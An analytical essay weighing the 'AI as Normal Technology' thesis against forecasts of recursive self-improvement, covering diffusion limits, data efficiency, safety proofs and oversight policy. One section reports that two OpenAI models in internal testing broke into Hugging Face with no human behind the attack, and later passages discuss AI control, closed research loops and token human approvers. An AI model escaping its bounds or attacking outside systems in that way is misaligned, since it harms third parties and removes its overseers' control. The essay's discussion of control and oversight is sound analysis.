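Narayanan gave the fullest account of these limits in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He points out that the hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, so they would also slow a superintelligence trying to cure cancer, as people often expect one to do. Other limits are natural. Nobody will ever predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere today grow into large ones. He thinks a surprising number of tasks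 have limits like this, and that people are already close to the best possible performance on them.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that society limits progress too. It says AI can't get far beyond existing human knowledge without interacting with people and organisations, or even experimenting on them, for instance to find out which economic policies work. It adds that societies probably won't let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and shouldn't.

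Narayanan concludes in the keynote that people confuse RSI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and he thinks none of them implies any of the others. He accepts that a company could achieve RSI in the lab. But he thinks today's models already have the potential to transform the economy, and that people will take a couple of decades to realise that potential as they deal with unreliable agents, old computer systems and regulation. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster improvement in models from wider effects on society, and suggests that better capabilities will remove fewer of the barriers than people assume.

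Clinical trials are good evidence that progress can't be instant, but weaker evidence that it must be slow. Suppose a company tests ten drugs at once in trials that take ten years, and one of them works. If AI chose better candidates and five worked, the company would get five new treatments in that decade instead of one. Medicine would advance five times as fast, even though each trial still took ten years.

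### A lower bar than superintelligence

The weather example has a different problem, which is that the limit applies to people too. In a joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the AI forecasters that things would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Strong AGI only has to match top humans at virtually everything, while being faster and cheaper. An AI that was only as good as a human weather forecaster could therefore still take the forecaster's job, even though neither could predict the weather a year ahead.

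According to the statement, matching people would be enough. When ordinary AI automates a task, the people who did it can usually move to another. Strong AGI would by definition be at least as good as they are at moving to new tasks, so people would have no other work to take up.

Both sides apply the same reasoning to AI research before strong AGI. If AI automates part of the research, something else becomes the bottleneck, and progress speeds up, "but not dramatically so". The forecasters add in a footnote that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI. A year later, according to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic disclosed in documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The joint statement doesn't quantify "dramatically", so the disclosure doesn't contradict it, but the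 two sides may have agreed on less than they thought.

To defend the normal-technology thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor need a reason to think that a lab can't reach strong AGI. Limits that rule out only a godlike superintelligence are not enough.

### What a lab can't teach its own AI

In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any kind of AGI is "a joint property of the system and its environment", so nobody will develop it in a lab, for example by making language models bigger. They expect that building it will require a feedback loop with the real world, which will limit the pace of progress. They accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives within the decade. If it comes more gradually, they think their framework might remain useful on the way there.

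An AI accountant may know the tax code perfectly, but whether it can do the job also depends on which files it can open, whether it knows which clients tend to forget things, and what the partner is willing to sign. Narayanan says that much of the knowledge in professions like law and medicine is tacit, and that someone has to make it available to the models. A lab can't produce that knowledge by running more experiments on its own chips.

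Narayanan's group at Princeton has some evidence that progress in the lab leaves out things users need. They tested models that three leading companies released over roughly two years, measuring reliability separately from accuracy. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company could use it for those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Accuracy rose dramatically over the period, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The gap is real, but it isn't obviously a limit outside labs, because the group measured reliability with benchmarks, and a lab could train its models internally to do better on them.

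The idea of a joint property also depends partly on definition. The two sides define strong AGI mainly by its ability to learn, adapt and handle new situations. An excellent accountant is of little use in her first few weeks at an unfamiliar firm, but nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. An AI that could learn a new job as quickly as she does would meet the definition before it had any experience of the firm. So the question is whether a lab can develop that ability to learn without first sending its AI into thousands of workplaces. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the statement that it can't, but they give no argument for it there.

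"AI as Normal Technology" is least persuasive about AI research itself. If ability depends on a system together with its environment, then AI research is the one occupation whose environment an AI company already owns, since the code, chips, records of past experiments and colleagues are all inside the company. An AI there could in principle keep improving its own research ability until it was superb at AI research, yet remain a novice at everything else. The forecasters would reply that such an AI would soon work on learning other tasks faster.

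Labs can also draw on experience from outside. Hundreds of millions of people use their chatbots, and the guide mentions OpenAI engineers who work with John Deere and directly with farmers on advice about pesticides. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of feedback in mind, and the example supports them in one respect, since OpenAI gets the feedback only as fast as farmers try the product.

### The teenager at the wheel

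Alexander replies that future AI may need much less feedback. In response to the essay's example of self-driving cars, he points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so any limit on how fast driving can be learned must be very high. He thinks teenagers probably learn faster than AI because they are more data-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example. He sees no reason to assume that AI will never become more data-efficient than it is now, or than people are. He expects data efficiency to improve along with AI's other skills as AI gets more compute and better algorithms and contributes more to its own development.

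He extends this to social knowledge. Some people become very good at social science mostly by reading history and talking to others, with few formal experiments. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and he asks how data-efficient an AI would have to be to learn something useful from them.

A reader who has taught adults to ride motorcycles objected to the AI Futures Project's reply in the comments. To take a corner, a rider has to push the handlebars in a direction that seems wrong, tilt the hips and shoulders, and do several other things at once. Teachers only tell students to look where the bike should go, and the students do nearly all of this without noticing. The reader suspects that people already have the necessary circuits, perhaps from balancing on two feet or chasing prey, and only have to connect them to new controls. If so, the teenager's twenty hours build on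 sixteen years of seeing and moving, and on a very long period of evolution.

This makes the teenager weaker evidence than Alexander suggests, since nobody knows how much of the teenager's ability comes from efficient learning. It doesn't show that AI can't do something similar, because a model also starts with a great deal already learned from text, images and video, and later training builds on that. The reader, who thinks the forecasters are probably right overall, claimed only that data efficiency is a less certain explanation than they suggest.

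A more serious difficulty is that a self-driving car that has learned to drive must still be shown to be safe. American drivers kill roughly one person for every hundred million miles they travel. If a fleet of self-driving cars covers *n* miles without a death, a statistician can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. To show in this way that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without killing anyone. A thousand cars, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would need three years, even if the AI had learned to drive in an hour. The teenager doesn't have to do this because examiners know how other teenagers who passed the test have driven since.

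Greater data efficiency lets AI learn from fewer examples, but much of what slows its use in hospitals and on roads is the need to prove that it works safely. Simulations and counts of near misses can shorten the wait for that proof if regulators trust them. Chatbot conversations also provide limited evidence, because they record the questions and answers but seldom whether the advice worked.

Proof is much less necessary inside an AI lab, because most failed experiments harm nobody. Alexander's reply is therefore strongest for AI research itself and weakest for roads and hospitals, the source of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples.

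### Could AI clear its own path?

Alexander also answers that a superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. He cites signs that governments are already open to AI. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used it daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. He accepts that AI will face more barriers in industry, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories, but he doesn't think these are insurmountable.

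This answer can only apply to deployment. An AI must already be superintelligent to talk its way past the obstacles, so it can't use that ability to remove obstacles to its own creation. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a lab needs years of experience outside the lab to build such a system, the argument about bureaucracies doesn't apply until those years have passed.

Faster progress inside labs could overcome some limits outside them, because many of those limits are rules that people made and can repeal. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but a minister who approves a popular drug sooner isn't acting against her interests. A good briefing and the news that a rival country had already approved the drug might be enough to persuade her. "AI as Normal Technology" also leaves out military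 AI, because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. This is a large omission from an argument about slow adoption, since armed forces compete with each other and can order people to adopt a technology.

However, the figures on government use don't show much about AI's influence on policy, since an official could use it every day just to tidy up emails. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about doctors in the guide. The American Medical Association reported that a majority of doctors were using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

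In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to AI systems. The "should be" is a recommendation. Clinical trials take years partly because bodies take time to respond and partly because societies have decided to demand strong evidence. Better AI can't change the time bodies need, but people could stop demanding strong evidence, and they might be more tempted to if AI kept producing promising drugs.

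### Slow reorganisation and sudden thresholds

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks an intelligence explosion would matter less than both sides suppose, because steady progress will already make AI superhuman in most fields within fairly few years. He also doubts that smooth progress in AI would produce smooth effects outside the labs. He argues on Noahpinion that firms usually adopt a technology once it is useful enough to pay for itself, and that productivity in that area then jumps and soon levels off. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines.

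Narayanan draws a different lesson from electrification. Factory owners first swapped their steam engines for electric generators and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that they could rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line, which also meant changing how they hired and trained workers.

The two accounts could both be true if each factory changed quickly once it was ready but factories became ready at different times. In that case, faster progress inside labs could speed up change outside them without removing any external limit. Suppose AI becomes good enough for one more industry every year until it has reached forty, and each industry takes ten years to reorganise from that point. The last one finishes in year 50. If AI improves four times as fast, it reaches the fortieth industry in year 10, and the last one finishes in year 20. The whole process ends thirty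 years sooner, although each industry still takes ten years, and all forty would be in upheaval at the same time in year 10.

The example assumes that industries are waiting for better AI. Narayanan disagrees, saying that AI's economic potential "is not gated by capability" because the potential already exists and industries still have to adapt to it. If he is right, faster progress in the labs would bring economic gains only slightly sooner. He is probably right about some industries and wrong about others. Software companies adopted coding agents soon after the agents became good enough, which looks much more like Smith's threshold than like a long-standing opportunity that companies had neglected.

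### Is RSI a crux for Narayanan and Kapoor too?

Narayanan and Kapoor say RSI isn't a crux for them, but admit they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. Narayanan went a little further in his July 2026 keynote, saying the normal-technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and giving RSI as the example. He then argued that RSI wouldn't put everyone out of work. The two remarks are consistent if he thinks RSI is one of the few things that could end the framework's usefulness, but probably won't.

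Whether faster progress inside labs could overcome limits outside them depends on what recursive self-improvement (RSI) means, and he describes two extremes. At one, a company might have a model suggest thousands of small changes to its successor, test them automatically and keep the ones that help. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", after the long-established practice of using software to tune the settings of a training run. At the other, a company might replace the creativity of the worldwide community of AI researchers, hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas feed into better systems.

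If recursive self-improvement (RSI) means automated tuning, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it isn't a crux. They can accept it, along with considerable gains in speed and efficiency, without changing the rest of their argument.

It is much harder to deny that AI replacing the whole research community would be a crux. An AI that could do this would have to handle new problems, learn from failure and come up with ideas as well as the best people in at least one demanding field. Narayanan and Kapoor have agreed that the normal-technology view would no longer hold if companies deployed, within a decade, an AI that could do so in virtually every field. To keep denying that recursive self-improvement is a crux, they have to believe that AI could replace every AI researcher in the world and still not learn other jobs quickly. That isn't absurd, because mistakes in AI research do little harm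 and the work is well recorded, unlike in nursing. But it is a particular claim about how well ability transfers between jobs, and their argument depends on it far more than on the general point that external limits exist.

Automated AI research poses a clearer challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument than to their economic argument about barriers to diffusion. According to the guide, a reader could coherently accept one argument without the other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI systems without solving alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as its makers intend. This depends on people being able to see what the AI is doing and step in. A research loop with nobody in it removes that oversight, a danger Narayanan himself raised in September 2026 as aisnakeoil. By his own account, then, RSI comes close to being a crux for their views on safety.

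### Harm before deployment

The events of July 2026 are a hard test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise at deployment, which they say gives individuals, organisations and governments many chances to shape the results. According to The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet*, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing was not yet on the market. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had notified law enforcement, and it emerged five days later that no human had been behind the attack. An outside company was therefore harmed by a model that nobody had deployed in the ordinary sense. If giving an agent tools and letting it act counts as deployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor could argue, their claim loses much of its value, because only OpenAI was in a position to prevent the harm. Hugging Face hadn't decided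 to adopt either model, and no regulator had a chance to approve or refuse their use.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which is partly about how new evidence has changed their views on safety. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they also say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem and will require investment as agents improve. A year earlier they had written that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They now support making AI companies liable for what their agents do and setting standards for how the companies govern themselves. Both proposals apply to a lab's conduct during development, when the original essay had considered intervention much less important than during deployment.

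### Rules for closed loops

The two sides are much closer on policy than in their forecasts. They agree in their joint statement that rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic, if it happened in secret, and that governments should watch for it. Narayanan and Kapoor can agree to this without expecting an intelligence explosion, because secrecy would prevent oversight and coordination however powerful the technology was. Both sides want companies to tell the public quickly about capability trends, how they control their models, and safety incidents.

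They also agree that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems, and their examples include data centres and technology companies. An AI that ran a lab's research by itself would choose what the data centre computed and what the company built next. Narayanan's September proposal that regulators concentrate on fully closed research loops fits well with what both sides had already signed.

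He prefers this to compute thresholds, which apply rules to any model trained with more than a set number of FLOPs. Companies can count FLOPs, but the thresholds go out of date as software improves. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOPs today will need about 10²⁵ in two years, and a threshold set between those figures will no longer cover it.

Closed loops are closer to the danger, but it is hard to tell when a loop has closed. A lab could keep a person in the process whose only job was to click "approve", much as the overloaded code reviewers did in He and colleagues' study. Narayanan asks for investment in human understanding and control of AI, as well as enough points for oversight. Dean Ball, who supports laws that require human control of AI development, says humans must be in control "not just in name but in actual fact". He also worries that fear of RSI will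 lead governments to treat all use of AI in AI research, which is now routine, as dangerous. OpenAI similarly says that agents that do several days of a researcher's work are not RSI.

Smith doubts that slowing down would achieve much. If an explosion starts at some level of ability, he says, halving the pace would only delay it from, say, 2028 to 2030. This objection is stronger against slowing progress in general than against a rule about closed loops, which would bar labs from handing certain work over to AI at any pace.

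Any such rule would depend on outsiders knowing what happens inside the labs. Both sides could act soonest on the joint statement's call for openness, but it has already met resistance, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's report showed.
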